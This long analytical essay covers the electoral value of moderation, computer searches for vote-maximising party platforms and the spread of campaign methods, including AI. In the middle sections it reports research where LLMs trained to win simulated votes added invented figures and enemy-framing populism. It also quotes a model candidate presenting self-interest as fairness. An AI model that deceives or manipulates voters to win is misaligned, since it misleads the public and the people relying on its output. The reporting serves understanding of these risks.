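They want the party to talk more about the cost of living and to change unpopular positions on issues such as immigration and public safety. But they would keep left-wing policies that poll well, including a $15 minimum wage and higher taxes on the wealthy. By "moderate" they mean "taking popular, often heterodox positions", not standing in the middle of a left–right scale. It would be surprising if moderation in that sense did not help at all, and the dispute is about how much it helps.

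Polls about unpopular policies don't measure how many votes a party would gain by changing them, because people often vote for a party despite disliking some of its policies. Bazelon and colleagues rely largely on estimates from the election analysts at Split Ticket, who compare each candidate's result with what they would expect given the district, incumbency and other factors. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) uses eight years of congressional elections to defend the finding that moderates do better. According to Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake*, Split Ticket's figures put moderates about 4 points ahead of the median Democrat, while a similar measure built by Morris puts them about 1 point ahead.

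Bonica and Jake Grumbach make the critics' fullest case in a Boston Review essay (2026). They compared Split Ticket's scores with a simpler measure, how far a candidate ran ahead of the party's presidential nominee, and found that this explained less than a third of the score. The rest came from adjustments that Split Ticket does not publish. A fair comparison has to adjust for incumbency, but outsiders can't check whether Split Ticket's adjustments are reasonable. Bonica and Grumbach tried dozens of alternatives and never got an effect close to Split Ticket's.

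Bonica and Grumbach make a similar objection to an October 2025 editorial in The New York Times, which credited moderates with an electoral advantage. Morris (2025), in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*, puts the claimed advantage at about 4 points. The newspaper had compared candidates endorsed by centrist campaign groups with all other candidates, including those with no money in hopeless districts. On this measure, candidates endorsed by progressive groups also beat everyone else, but they no longer did once Bonica and Grumbach adjusted for fundraising and incumbency. This is a convincing reason not to rely on the newspaper's figure.

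Their own conclusion, that moderation has had no consistent effect since Trump entered politics, is less secure. Part of the evidence comes from close primaries, a method that Hall and Thompson consider too weak for recent elections. Another part is that 21 of the 22 Democratic incumbents who lost competitive seats between 2016 and 2024 were moderates. But by their own account, moderates hold nearly all such seats, so most of the losers would be moderates even if moderation helped.

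The columnist Matthew Yglesias replied in Boston Review that a gain of one or two points is enormous compared with what campaigns get from advertising or canvassing, and would have been enough to win in 2016 and 2024. Experiments on campaign contact support the comparison, since most found effects near zero in general elections. Morris considers a gain of about the same size too small and unreliable to build a strategy on. He reads Broockman and Kalla's experiment as showing a gain of 1 to 2 points of margin when every voter knows every position, and perhaps half as much in a real campaign.

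So the two sides now disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether it is worth pursuing. A party choosing between methods should side with Yglesias, unless changing its position has a downside that the estimates leave out.

The midterms of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, did not settle how many votes moderation wins. Third Way's *Moderates Made Democratic Majorities* credits moderates with flipping the decisive seats. Jacobin's *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026), by Matt Bruenig, gives them a minuscule advantage at best. Each conclusion fits its publisher's politics, since Third Way campaigns for moderates and Jacobin is a socialist magazine. Moderates usually run in the seats that can change hands, so they would flip most of those seats in any good year for their party. *Leftists Weren't the Only Ones Who Moderated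 In the Midterms* (Aronoff, 2026) adds that progressives and centrists had both softened some positions before the vote. If so, comparing the two groups can't show how much either gained by doing so.

### What a party loses by moving

Voters may not believe the new position. Bonica and Grumbach argue that people see politicians who visibly chase the centre as unprincipled, and note that Kamala Harris lost in 2024 despite dropping earlier progressive positions. One defeat can't show what would have happened if she had kept them. Both sides also cite Jared Golden, a moderate Democrat from Maine, as evidence. Welcome's *New Research on How Moderation Works* presents him as the only Democrat to win a district that Trump carried by 10 points, with an advertisement in which he broke with the party on four issues in nine seconds. Bonica and Grumbach point out that by October 2025 his favourability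 had fallen to 16%, and he chose not to run again. Both accounts are accurate, and it may be easier to win an election with a reputation for independence than to keep that reputation.

Voters could find a new platform even less credible if they know the party took it from an AI model. Politicians who change position without a model can at least say they changed their minds after listening to people.

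Activists often dislike moves to the centre. National Affairs' *Getting the Vote* summarises experiments in which local party leaders chose between more centrist and more extreme candidates. Democrats preferred the extremist by about 2 to 1 and Republicans by 10 to 1. Republican leaders were especially likely to believe that extremists can win, so better predictions of the vote might change some of their minds. In state legislative primaries, extreme candidates still have as large an advantage as they did two decades ago, so a politician who moves to the centre to win the general election may lose the primary.

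The evidence on donors is mixed. Bazelon and colleagues cite research showing that both large and small Democratic donors are to the left of the party's voters, which suggests that moving to the centre would cost the party donations. But Meisels, a political scientist, studied close House primaries from 1980 to 2020 and found that extreme and moderate nominees raised similar amounts for the general election. A study by Andrew Myers, as summarised by PoliSciData, finds that donors do give less to extremists, though the penalty has fallen by nearly half since about 2000. Neither Meisels's study nor Myers's suggests that a party's nominees would raise much less money by moderating.

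Supporters at the far end of the party can leave. In a two-party system, this mostly means not voting. Bonica and Grumbach tracked more than 120 million people across five elections and found that progressive candidates bring out slightly more registered Democrats. Where more parties compete, voters can switch to another party. Bonica and Grumbach cite research showing that centre-left parties in Europe that adopted anti-immigration positions gained nothing and lost more voters to the radical right. This contradicts the simplest spatial model, in which moving towards a rival always takes votes from it. Copying a rival's position can also make the issue more prominent and the rival more respectable.

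### When a change of platform would decide an election

These pieces allow a rough estimate. Suppose 20% of voters notice that a party has changed its position, and on balance 3 in every 100 of them switch to the party. Suppose the party also loses 0.2 percentage points because some existing supporters stay at home or leave for a party on its flank. In an election with 10 million voters, 2 million notice the change, and the party gains 60,000 of them but loses 20,000 existing supporters. Its net gain is 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points.

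The assumption of 3 in 100 is close to the 2.8 that the 2024 voter survey would imply for a position that 60% of people like. The total is also consistent with Morris's reading of Broockman and Kalla. Half of their 1 to 2 points of margin is 0.5 to 1 point, or 0.25 to 0.5 points of vote share if the votes come from the rival. The total is more than ten times the 0.03 points in the earlier example of a campaign using chatbots, though both figures depend heavily on guesses.

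The result depends most on how many people notice the change. If only 5% do, the party wins 0.15 points. Its activists are likely to be among that 5%, so it may still lose the full 0.2 points and end up worse off. If half of all voters notice, the party wins 1.5 points, but more of its supporters will notice too. If it loses them at the same rate as before, one for every 100 people who notice, it will lose 0.5 points, for a net gain of 1 point.

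If votes move only between a party and its main rival, a gain of 0.4 points shifts the margin by 0.8, which reverses only a defeat smaller than that. Romney would still have narrowly lost Florida in 2012, where he trailed by about 0.9 points. Harris would still have lost the national vote in 2024, when Trump won 49.8% to her 48.3%, as *Now What* in the Claremont Review of Books reports. But Republicans won the House that year by 220 seats to 215, so Democrats needed only three more to take control. A party that gained 0.8 points of margin everywhere would win every seat it had been losing by less than that.

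Under proportional representation, a gain of 0.4 percentage points adds about two seats in a parliament of 500. Those seats could decide which coalition has a majority. In a country that requires 5% of the vote to enter parliament, the same gain could lift a small party from 4.7% to 5.1% and win it far more than two seats.

An AI adviser would account for only part of any such gain. Bazelon and colleagues identified unpopular positions with ordinary surveys, and a party can do the same. If a party's own pollsters would have found a change worth 0.3 percentage points and a model finds one worth 0.4, the model adds 0.1 points, or 10,000 votes in 10 million.

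## What happens when an algorithm searches for a winning platform

A party that wants to win votes by changing its positions has to search a huge number of possible changes for the right one. Strategists do this with polls, focus groups and argument. Researchers have used computer programs, at first with simple rules and more recently with LLMs. The voters in this research are almost always simulated, so it is better evidence of how such a search behaves than of how many real votes it would win.

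### The task

Kollman, Miller and Page (1993), in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes*, put the problem in a form that a program can work on. A platform is a list of positions, one for each issue. Every voter has a preferred position on each issue and a strength, which is how much the issue matters to that voter. A voter's satisfaction with a platform is

U = −Σ s(x − y)²

where x is the voter's preferred position on an issue, y is the party's position, s is the strength, and Σ means adding up over all the issues. A perfect match scores zero, and everything else is negative. Suppose a voter wants taxes at 3 and cares a lot (strength 2), and wants policing at 7 and cares less (strength 1). A party at 4 on taxes and 7 on policing scores −2. A party at 3 and 5 scores −4, so the voter chooses the first party.

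The party's task is to choose the platform with the highest expected V, where V is the share of voters who prefer its platform to its rival's. It must use an expected value because it knows voters' preferences only from polls and can't be sure what the rival will do.

With ten issues and nine possible positions on each, there are about 3.5 billion possible platforms, so a party that tests 40 during a campaign has tried almost none of them.

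There may also be no best platform to find. Suppose three voters rank platforms A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so every platform loses to another. Kollman and colleagues cite a 1976 result by Richard McKelvey, which implies that in most elections with several issues, a challenger who knows every voter's preferences can always find a platform that beats the incumbent's. Real challengers often lose, so their search must be far from perfect. If both parties could search perfectly, the advantage would go to whichever announced its platform last.

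### Climbing a small hill

Hill-climbing, the simplest search method, tries a small change and keeps it if it wins more votes. Suppose nine voters stand at 10, 20, 35, 42, 54, 58, 66, 80 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rival is at 70. The party starts at 10 and can test steps of 10 in either direction. Each voter chooses the nearer party, so the dividing line is halfway between the two.

| Party's position | Dividing line | Votes out of 9 |
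|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 3 |
| 20 | 45 | 4 |
| 30 | 50 | 4 |
| 40 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 60 | 6 |

The party tries position 20, gains a vote and moves there. It then tries 30 and gains nothing, so it stays at 20 and loses by 4 votes to 5. If it had tested a step of 20 from there, it would have found the winning position at 40. Larger steps help a party cross stretches where small moves gain no votes, but real supporters may not tolerate such large shifts.

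The rival can search too. If the party reaches 50, the rival can move from 70 to 60, which puts the dividing line back at 55 and wins back the voter at 58.

This party also knows exactly how many votes each position would win. A real party has to rely on polls, and the differences it needs to detect are small. The rough estimate of the gain from a successful change of platform was 0.4 percentage points of vote share. If a party polls 1,000 people about each of two platforms that differ by that much, using a separate sample for each, it will pick the worse one about 43% of the time. With 10,000 people per platform it will still be wrong 29% of the time, and it would need about 85,000 per platform to get that down to 5%. A hill-climber that relies on ordinary polls will therefore often move to a worse platform. Synthetic voters would remove the sampling noise cheaply, but not any bias in favour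 of one platform.

### Parties that learn from polls

Kollman, Miller and Page (1992), in *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*, replaced the fully informed parties of earlier theory with ones that learn about voters from polls and improve their platforms gradually. The three search methods they tested gave similar results. The parties tended to converge however intelligently they searched, though a challenger facing many complex issues could fail to beat a well-placed incumbent.

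Their 1993 paper explains the methods and tests them on different kinds of voters. Each simulation had 2,501 voters and ten issues. The winner of each election kept its platform, and the loser searched for a better one by polling 251 voters at a time. Kollman and colleagues compare each method to a way that real parties work:

- Hill-climbing is like a party that fine-tunes its candidate's positions with polls and focus groups.
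- Random search tests a batch of nearby platforms and takes the best, like a party choosing among volunteers for a nomination.
- A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of platforms, copies the more successful ones, swaps positions between them and makes occasional random changes. This resembles an internal debate in which candidates borrow each other's ideas.

They treat each possible platform as a point on a landscape, with its vote share as the height. If the landscape has one smooth hill, any method that goes uphill will reach the top, but if it is rugged, with many peaks, hill-climbing can get stuck on a low one. The landscapes were smoothest when voters cared most about the issues on which their own views were moderate. On the more rugged ones, the genetic algorithm did comparatively better, and random search often beat hill-climbing because it looked at more starting directions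 before taking a step.

By the fourth election, the winning platform was always among the most central 1% of all possible platforms, meaning those closest overall to what voters wanted on the issues they cared about. The two parties' platforms still stayed some distance apart. Challengers almost always won the first election, but by the tenth they won only about a quarter of the time. Incumbents became hard to beat because they had already found good platforms and there was less left to gain, although nothing in the model favours them directly.

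This suggests that a real party gains most from better search when its rival has a poor platform and has not searched much, and that the benefit shrinks over successive elections. The genetic algorithm moved parties away from their initial platforms faster, but by the tenth election all three methods had moved them about equally far. *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting* (Miller and Stadler, 1994) studied a smoother case in which voters are more likely, but not certain, to choose the party they prefer. Parties that made small changes in whichever direction gained votes ended up at the same platform wherever they had started, which was the average of voters' preferred positions, weighted by how much they cared.

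Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2006) reach a related conclusion with fewer assumptions about how parties search. If winners keep their platform and losers look for a new one, the governing party eventually adopts the platform that would beat every other, provided one exists. An AI model may therefore help a party sooner reach a platform it would have found anyway.

All of these models assume that voters see each platform perfectly. But *Why parties gain votes when the public perceives them shifting* (Adams et al., 2023) finds that election results respond to the changes voters perceive, not to changes in the manifesto.

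Real parties also care about policy. Kollman and colleagues got much the same results when they gave their parties an ideology. But Lindvall, Rueda and Zhai, who study the main parties of left and right in 20 democracies since the 1960s, argue that the influence of ideology depends on what parties know. Parties have a strong incentive to follow the median voter when that voter's position is well known, but uncertainty makes leaders more willing to bet that the policies they prefer will also win votes. If they are right, a model that made forecasts more certain would push a party towards vote-seeking positions even if people still took every decision, because its leaders would find it harder to believe that their preferred policies might be popular.

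The 1993 paper reports no contests between parties using different search methods. A party deciding whether to pay for a better method would want to know how such contests turn out.

### A tournament of party strategies

Fowler and Laver (2008) ran such contests in *A tournament of party decision rules*. They copied the idea from Robert Axelrod, who had invited researchers to submit strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, and played the strategies against each other. Fowler and Laver asked for rules that choose a party's position on two policy dimensions, and tested every rule against all the others in long simulations.

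Fowler (2006), in *The Tournament of Party Strategies*, gives the code for an early version, whose settings may differ from those of the published runs. It has 1,000 voters, most of them near the centre, who always choose the nearest party. Parties see nine polls between elections and can move after each one. A new party enters after every election, and a party that gets less than 10% of the vote in two elections in a row dies. There are four basic rules:

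- Sticker never moves.
- Aggregator moves to the average position of its current supporters.
- Hunter repeats its last move if that move gained support. Otherwise it turns round and sets off in a random direction somewhere behind it.
- Predator moves towards the largest party, or stays put if it is the largest.

Hunter is a hill-climbing algorithm that uses only one piece of information, whether its last step helped. It did best of the four, according to Good Authority, which also describes 25 rules that other scholars submitted. Sixteen of those did worse than Sticker, which never changes its platform.

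The winning rule came from Kevin Quinn, and Fowler and Laver's summary of it was "a satisficing parasite with a secret handshake". Satisficing means settling for a result that is good enough. Quinn's parties behaved as follows:

1. A party with enough votes to survive made only tiny random moves. These had an unusual size, by which other parties using the rule could recognise it.
2. A party without enough votes picked at random another party that was safely above the threshold, and moved very close to it.
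3. If the chosen party turned out to be using the same rule, it left that party alone.

A party that has enough votes must be in a decent position, so a struggling party that follows the rule can move there and take a share of its support without working out what voters want. This works only while some other party is finding good positions. If every party copied, they would crowd around the same few positions, and none would discover that voters elsewhere had nobody to vote for.

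Rules tended to do well if they kept their parties about one standard deviation from the centre, close enough to win many voters but far enough out to avoid the other parties crowded there. Rules that moved their parties to the centre did much worse, as did those that settled further out, such as Aggregator. Parties that moved a long way between elections also did badly. The difference from Kollman and colleagues' central platforms is probably due to the number of parties. The centre is the safest position when there are only two, but a central party with several rivals loses voters on every side.

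Fowler and Laver then reran the simulations so that a rule was more likely to be selected if parties using it had done well before. Quinn's rule increased its lead. Fowler and Laver warn that the results depend heavily on which rules people happened to submit, and a parasitic rule does need other rules it can exploit. But the rerun shows how selection pressure can spread a method that adds no knowledge of voters.

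Most of the rules submitted to the tournament did no better than leaving the platform unchanged, which suggests that a vendor selling a party an AI strategist should have to show that its advice does better. The tournament also suggests that copying a successful rival can compete with any search for new positions. *Exploring the Effects of Party Policy Diffusion on Parties' Election Strategies* argues that real parties already gain support by following successful parties abroad, because this helps them locate their own median voter. An AI model that recommended positions based on past winners would do much the same.

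The secret handshake is harder to apply to real parties. It helped because the tournament scored each rule by how well all the parties using it did, so a rule scored better if those parties spared each other. An individual party has no such reason to spare a rival. A company that sold the same model to several parties might have one, but there is no evidence that any company has tried this.

In later work with Ernest Sergenti, Laver added a fifth rule, Explorer. In the code accompanying Laver's *Party competition Ch7*, a party using Explorer tries random positions close to its last election platform during the campaign. At the election, it adopts the position that got the most support if that position beats the old platform. A real party can try out positions by leaking them to the press, but it risks annoying its supporters. With synthetic voters, it could try hundreds in private. Laver's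 code also includes versions of Hunter, Predator and Explorer in which a party stops searching once its vote share passes a "comfort threshold", as in Quinn's rule.

Winning votes and representing voters can require different rules for choosing a platform. *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator (2018)* reports Laver and Sergenti's finding that Aggregator, which did poorly in the tournament, is the best rule for matching parties' positions to what voters prefer. Aggregator moves a party to where its supporters are, while Hunter looks for positions that will attract more supporters. A party that asks an AI model to maximise votes is asking it to do what Hunter does.

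*Party Competition with Costly Voting* (Mustillo, 2026) extends a model from Laver and Sergenti's book by adding a cost of voting, so that some people stay at home. This matters for parties whose supporters might not turn out for a more moderate platform.

### Training a language model on simulated votes

These rules could change a party's position on a map but couldn't write its campaign messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely available LLMs, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win simulated elections by writing campaign statements. Each model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote a one-paragraph statement, with instructions to make it compelling while staying faithful to the biography.

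The voters were 20 characters played by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Each read two statements, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou's example characters are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so the voters were not a representative electorate.

El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 candidates and tested them on another 1,024. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two statements for the same candidate, the voters choose between them, and the training discards the loser. It then adjusts the model to make the winning statement more likely. In symbols, the training minimises

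Loss(RFT) = −E[log P(m | a)]

where a is the biography, m is the winning statement together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, P is the probability that the model would produce m, and E is the average over all candidates. The loss falls as the probability of the winning statements rises.

The second method, text feedback, also uses the voters' comments. The model has to predict what each voter thought of the two statements, so it can learn which parts of a statement people liked:

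Loss(TFB) = Loss(RFT) − λ E[Σ log P(t | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here t is one voter's comment, m₁ and m₂ are the two statements, and Σ sums over the 20 voters. El and Zou set λ, the weight given to the comments, to 1.

Neither formula contains a term for truth. The prompt includes an instruction to stay faithful, but training rewards whichever statement won, even if the model didn't follow it.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones, using another model, GPT-4o, to count populist language and a kind of disinformation.

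| Model and training | Share of votes against the untrained model | Statements with populist language | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | From 26.7% to 30.0% (up 12.5%) | From 5.7% to 7.0% (up 22.3%) |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | From 26.7% to 29.9% (up 11.9%) | From 5.7% to 7.2% (up 26.8%) |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | From 23.0% to 24.5% (up 6.2%) | From 5.1% to 6.4% (up 26.2%) |
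| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | From 23.0% to 25.0% (up 8.5%) | From 5.1% to 6.4% (up 26.2%) |

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% rise in votes won with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language. The first figure comes from Llama with text feedback, while the other two come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. The table still supports the general claim, since votes, populism and disinformation rose in all four cases. But the percentages make the changes look larger than they are. A relative increase of 26.2% in disinformation, for example, means about 1.3 more statements containing it in every 100.

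The disinformation measure is also narrow. GPT-4o checked whether a statement contained numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the prompt, so it would have missed an invented endorsement and counted a true statistic from outside the prompt as disinformation. To measure populism, GPT-4o looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". This is a rough measure of style, and plenty of honest politicians use such phrases.

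As a check, El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language again increased, by 19.3% on average, and the models gained more votes than before. Disinformation did not increase on average. The increase in populism therefore seems fairly robust, but whether models make up more numbers depends on who the simulated voters are.

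El and Zou tested the trained models' persuasiveness on real people only in the sales task, a parallel experiment in which the models wrote product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is encouraging for the method, but only 38 people made all those choices, so the result is less certain than El and Zou's statistical test implies. It is also not evidence about elections. Voters in a general election usually see a party label, whereas the simulated voters compared two texts about the same candidate and had little except the wording to go on, so the gain in a real election would probably be much smaller than 4.9 points.

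The models did not choose any positions either, but they could change what a candidate seemed to be running on. For one candidate, whose policies stayed the same, the untrained model wrote of a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions introduced an enemy, writing of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

The experiment also shows how competition can leave everybody worse off. When El and Zou had the two trained versions compete, text feedback beat rejection fine-tuning by only 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. If both parties used the same method, their gains would cancel out, as with rival chatbots, but both would still be more populist than before.

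A party could afford to do this, since one training run took an hour or two on a single high-end chip. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on the election task, but no company can block a party that downloads a free model and trains it on its own computers.

### Candidates that write their own tax platforms

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, language models do choose policies and campaign on them. Llama-3.1-8B plays a population of workers with different skills, jobs and opinions, who decide how many hours to work. It also plays a planner who sets income tax rates. In the basic version, the planner is unelected and aims to raise the workers' total welfare, with extra weight for those on low incomes.

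Two findings from this version apply to any search for a policy. The planner did best when its prompt included instructions both to try new tax rates and to stick with good ones it had found. It reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare with both instructions, 77.9% without the instruction to explore, and 63.0% without the instruction to stick with what worked. It also did much better when workers had more time to adjust between rate changes, reaching 62.3% of the best result with 8 steps between changes and 90% with 128. A party that judges a new position by the next week's polls may also be judging it too early.

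In the democratic version, the workers hold an election every tax year. Each candidate publishes a specific set of tax rates, and the majority decides. One candidate planned to cut rates for middle incomes and raise them slightly for incomes above $1 million. It explained that this "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". The candidate was itself a worker, and it was presenting its own interests as everyone's. Voters could read this explanation because candidates had to publish their reasoning, which a party that uses a model to choose its platform does not have to do.

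With three workers, two kept electing each other and set taxes that suited them both, leaving the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner had an unusually good policy and drifted when the policy was poor. Karten and colleagues see this turnover as a useful way to try out policies, and say it can do better than a fixed, theoretically optimal tax when people want different things.

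The three-worker result implies that if a party tells a model to maximise votes, that instruction gives it no reason to offer anything to people outside the majority it has found. People in a party sometimes make such offers anyway, from principle or because they expect to need those voters later. But the result comes from a tiny simulated society in which a single small model played everybody, so it shows only that this kind of exclusion can arise without anyone programming it.

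No published study appears to have both let a language model choose a party's positions on many issues against a rival that responds and tested the resulting platform on real voters. A party could try most of this in private by asking a model for one platform and its strategists for another, then testing both, along with its current platform, on a large sample of voters.

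## How electoral competition spreads campaign methods

A campaign method can spread in three ways. Voters can replace politicians who don't use it with ones who do. Losing parties can copy it from the winner. Or parties can adopt it before anyone knows whether it works, because they fear their rivals will. All three are forms of selection pressure, the tendency of competition to make successful or seemingly successful methods more common. But only the first requires the method to win votes. Losing parties may copy a method because a winner used it, even if it didn't help the winner.

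### How fast replacement works

Suppose many districts each hold a race between two evenly matched parties, and some of the parties use AI. A party's vote share varies randomly around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of results fall between 45% and 55%. Using AI adds 0.5 points to a party's share. That is slightly more than the rough estimate of the gain from a successful platform change, and about five times what an AI adviser might add beyond what a party's own pollsters achieve.

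A party that uses AI against one that doesn't can expect 50.5% of the vote. It still loses if bad luck lowers its share by more than half a point, so its chance of winning, p, is only 54%.

Now suppose that after each election a copy of the winner replaces every loser. If a share x of parties use AI and opponents meet at random, 2x(1 − x) of the races are between a user and a non-user. Only these races can change the total. Users hold half the places in them before the election and, on average, a share p afterwards. The share of parties using AI therefore grows at each election by

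x(1 − x)(2p − 1)

At 10%, the share grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.08, or about 0.7 percentage points, each election. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 55 elections, or 110 years in the US House of Representatives. If AI added 5 points instead of 0.5, the same rise would take seven elections.

Replacement would be even slower in practice, because defeated parties seldom disappear or change all their methods. If only one loser in four became a copy of the winner, it would take about 220 elections instead of 55. Most races are also uneven, so the gain from AI would hardly affect which party survives. A party that can expect 60% of the vote wins 97.7% of the time without AI and 98.2% with it.

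The model also treats luck in each race as independent, whereas a national swing helps or hurts most of a party's candidates at once. If one party uses AI much more than the other, the candidates who use it may nearly all win or nearly all lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

Where more than two parties compete, there is no single loser to replace. Under proportional representation, a party that gains 0.5 points wins a few more seats, and its rivals win slightly fewer and carry on. Selection is harsh only at the threshold for entering parliament. If a small party expects to win exactly the required 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a gain of 0.5 points raises its chance of getting in from 50% to 69%. But that gain is a tenth of the party's vote. A rise from 50% to 50.5% increases a large party's vote by only 1%. If AI increases a party's vote by 1%, whatever the party's size, the small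 party gains 0.05 points and its chance rises only to 52%.

### How many races it takes to see the gain

A party can watch other parties' results and adopt whatever works before voters replace it, but only if it can tell what works. A gain of 0.5 points is very hard to detect when results vary randomly by 5 points.

Suppose an analyst compares the vote shares of candidates who used AI with those of similar candidates who didn't, with none of their opponents using it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs this many races in each group:

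n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 0.5² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two groups together would need more races than seven House elections provide, even if the analyst could use all 435 seats each time, and the AI would have changed greatly by then.

| Gain in vote share, in points | Chance of winning an even race | Elections to spread from 10% to 90% | Races needed in each group |
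|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | About 275 | About 39,200 |
| 0.5 | 54.0% | About 55 | About 1,570 |
| 1 | 57.9% | About 28 | About 390 |
| 5 | 84.1% | 7 | About 16 |

Comparing only wins and losses would require even more races, about 2,470 per group to detect a gain of 0.5 points. The calculation assumes that campaigns that use AI are otherwise like those that don't. Well-funded campaigns probably adopt new tools first and would do better anyway, so a careless comparison could make a useless tool look very helpful.

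If each loser copies the rival that beat it, methods spread exactly as slowly as they do by replacement, because in both cases a copy of the winner takes the loser's place. Methods spread much faster when many parties copy one famous winner. A hundred campaigns can adopt a president's methods after a single election, but they learn almost nothing from that election about which of the methods helped.

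If the gain from AI is small, proven success can't be the main reason parties adopt it. Adoption will depend far more on what people in politics believe, what vendors sell and which winners others imitate.

### How consultants earn a reputation

American candidates buy much of their strategy from consulting firms, which also help to write their platforms. Martin and Peskowitz (2015), in *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants*, found that firms' success in this market depends entirely on how many of their clients win, and not on the clients' vote shares, which contain much more information. For example, if a firm's advice raises a client's vote share from 40% to 45%, the race still counts as a loss for the firm.

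In *How to Judge Your Consultant*, published in Campaigns & Elections, Martin and Peskowitz explain to candidates why consultants are hard to judge. Good candidates can afford good consultants, campaigns often hire several firms at once, and few congressional races are close enough for the result to reveal much about a firm's work. Firms whose clients beat expectations earn no more in later years. Martin and Peskowitz recommend judging a firm by its whole record, after adjusting for the district, the opponent, incumbency and the national mood.

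That would be a big improvement, but it could not identify a small gain. If two firms have 20 clients each and only one has a method worth 0.5 points, the other firm's clients will have the better average result 38% of the time, even after perfect adjustment.

According to Marketplace's *Grading the political campaign manager* (2014), consultants usually advertise individual races in which they beat the odds rather than their full records. For example, Dave Brat's victory over Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, in a 2014 Republican primary made the reputation of Brat's campaign manager. A firm with enough clients will probably have an upset like this whether or not its advice is any good. If it has ten clients, each with a 10% chance of winning, it has a 65% chance of at least one victory.

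Journalists also attribute victories to whatever the winner was known for. Baldwin-Philippi recalls that until Hillary Clinton lost in 2016, news stories credited her data operation with giving her a crucial advantage. They then attributed Trump's victory to his use of Facebook data. She argues that faith in data wins contracts for consultancies and data companies, which then export their methods to other countries as the latest innovation. A campaign that buys an ineffective tool is unlikely to suffer beyond wasting money, so there is little to correct the mistake.

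### How Republicans responded to Obama's victory

The response to the 2012 election shows how quickly a defeated party can decide to copy the winner. Three months after the vote, OR/MS Today's *Analytics* (2013) reported that leading analytics practitioners in both camps thought better analytics had contributed significantly to Obama's win. They made their living from analytics, however, and the available evidence suggests the analysis itself was worth only a fraction of a percentage point.

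Republican leaders came to much the same view. The Republican National Committee's *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), which party chairman Reince Priebus ordered a month after the defeat, credits Obama's campaign with combining volunteers and analytics so well that it "contacted, persuaded and turned out their margin of victory". It notes that the campaign knocked on twice as many doors as Romney's and led among voters both campaigns contacted. Those facts are consistent with the conclusion, but they could also be explained by Obama being more popular and having more volunteers.

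The project surveyed 227 Republican campaign professionals, who rated the Democrats as better at 23 of 24 aspects of campaigning, with the widest gap in voter data and analytics. Data analytics also ranked first among 26 areas for improvement, with 35% of respondents putting it in their top three. The survey is good evidence of what Republican professionals believed, and those beliefs explain what the party did next. Many respondents had just lost to Obama and had read the same press coverage as everyone else, so their answers are weak evidence that analytics had won the election.

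The recommendations included a shared data platform, more analysts, a tour to train state parties and an institute to run experiments on registration, persuasion and turnout. The institute went beyond imitation, because a party that runs proper experiments can find out which of its new methods work, as Obama's campaign had done with its volunteers' phone calls. Republicans could have dropped whatever failed even if they had copied only the experiments.

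Republicans' fear of falling behind also played a part. WFAE (2013) put the party's question as "How do Republicans not only catch up but leapfrog that?" Some digital consultants thought the party lacked the skills and shouldn't try, while others called for more urgency. New suppliers soon appeared. The Commercial Dispatch reported that a group led by Alex Skatell, a former digital director for Republican campaigns, was quietly testing a system for sharing details of millions of voters. The Democrats had begun using similar technology years earlier.

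In March 2014, WNYC's *One Year After Party 'Autopsy,' GOP Touts Progress* reported that Sally Bradshaw, who had co-written the party's recommendations, attributed David Jolly's recent win in a special House election in Florida partly to a new canvassing app. One special election can't show whether an app won any votes, but an app that a winner has used is easy to recommend to the next candidate.

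The party that lost in 2012 survived, kept many of the same people, and changed its methods within about a year, so replacement can't explain any of this.

### How strategies travel between campaigns

The Republican case concerns a single party after a famous defeat, whereas Nyhan and Montgomery (2014), in *Connecting the Candidates*, looked for more routine copying among House candidates in 2002, 2004 and 2006. They identified more than $168 million in payments from campaigns to consulting firms, and treated two candidates as linked if each had paid the same firm at least $25,000 in one election. They then used other researchers' coding of candidates' websites to check whether linked candidates ran similar campaigns.

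Nyhan and Montgomery measured two features of a campaign. Risk-taking covered choices with uncertain consequences, such as attacking the opponent or stating many positions. Issue ownership was how much candidates focused on issues where voters trusted their party more. They controlled for party, year, region, incumbency and how favourable the district was. If a candidate's fellow clients scored one standard deviation higher on issue ownership, the candidate's score was about 0.35 standard deviations higher. The figure for risk-taking was 0.11, and that result was less robust.

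Candidates who share consultants might run similar campaigns because similar candidates hire the same firms. To check this, Nyhan and Montgomery repeatedly reassigned consultants at random among candidates of the same type, district or region. The real assignments explained the campaigns better than at least 95% of the random ones. Nyhan and Montgomery still could not rule out that candidates choose a firm because they already like its strategy or because the party steers them towards it. The results fit the idea that consultants spread strategies, but proving it would take an experiment.

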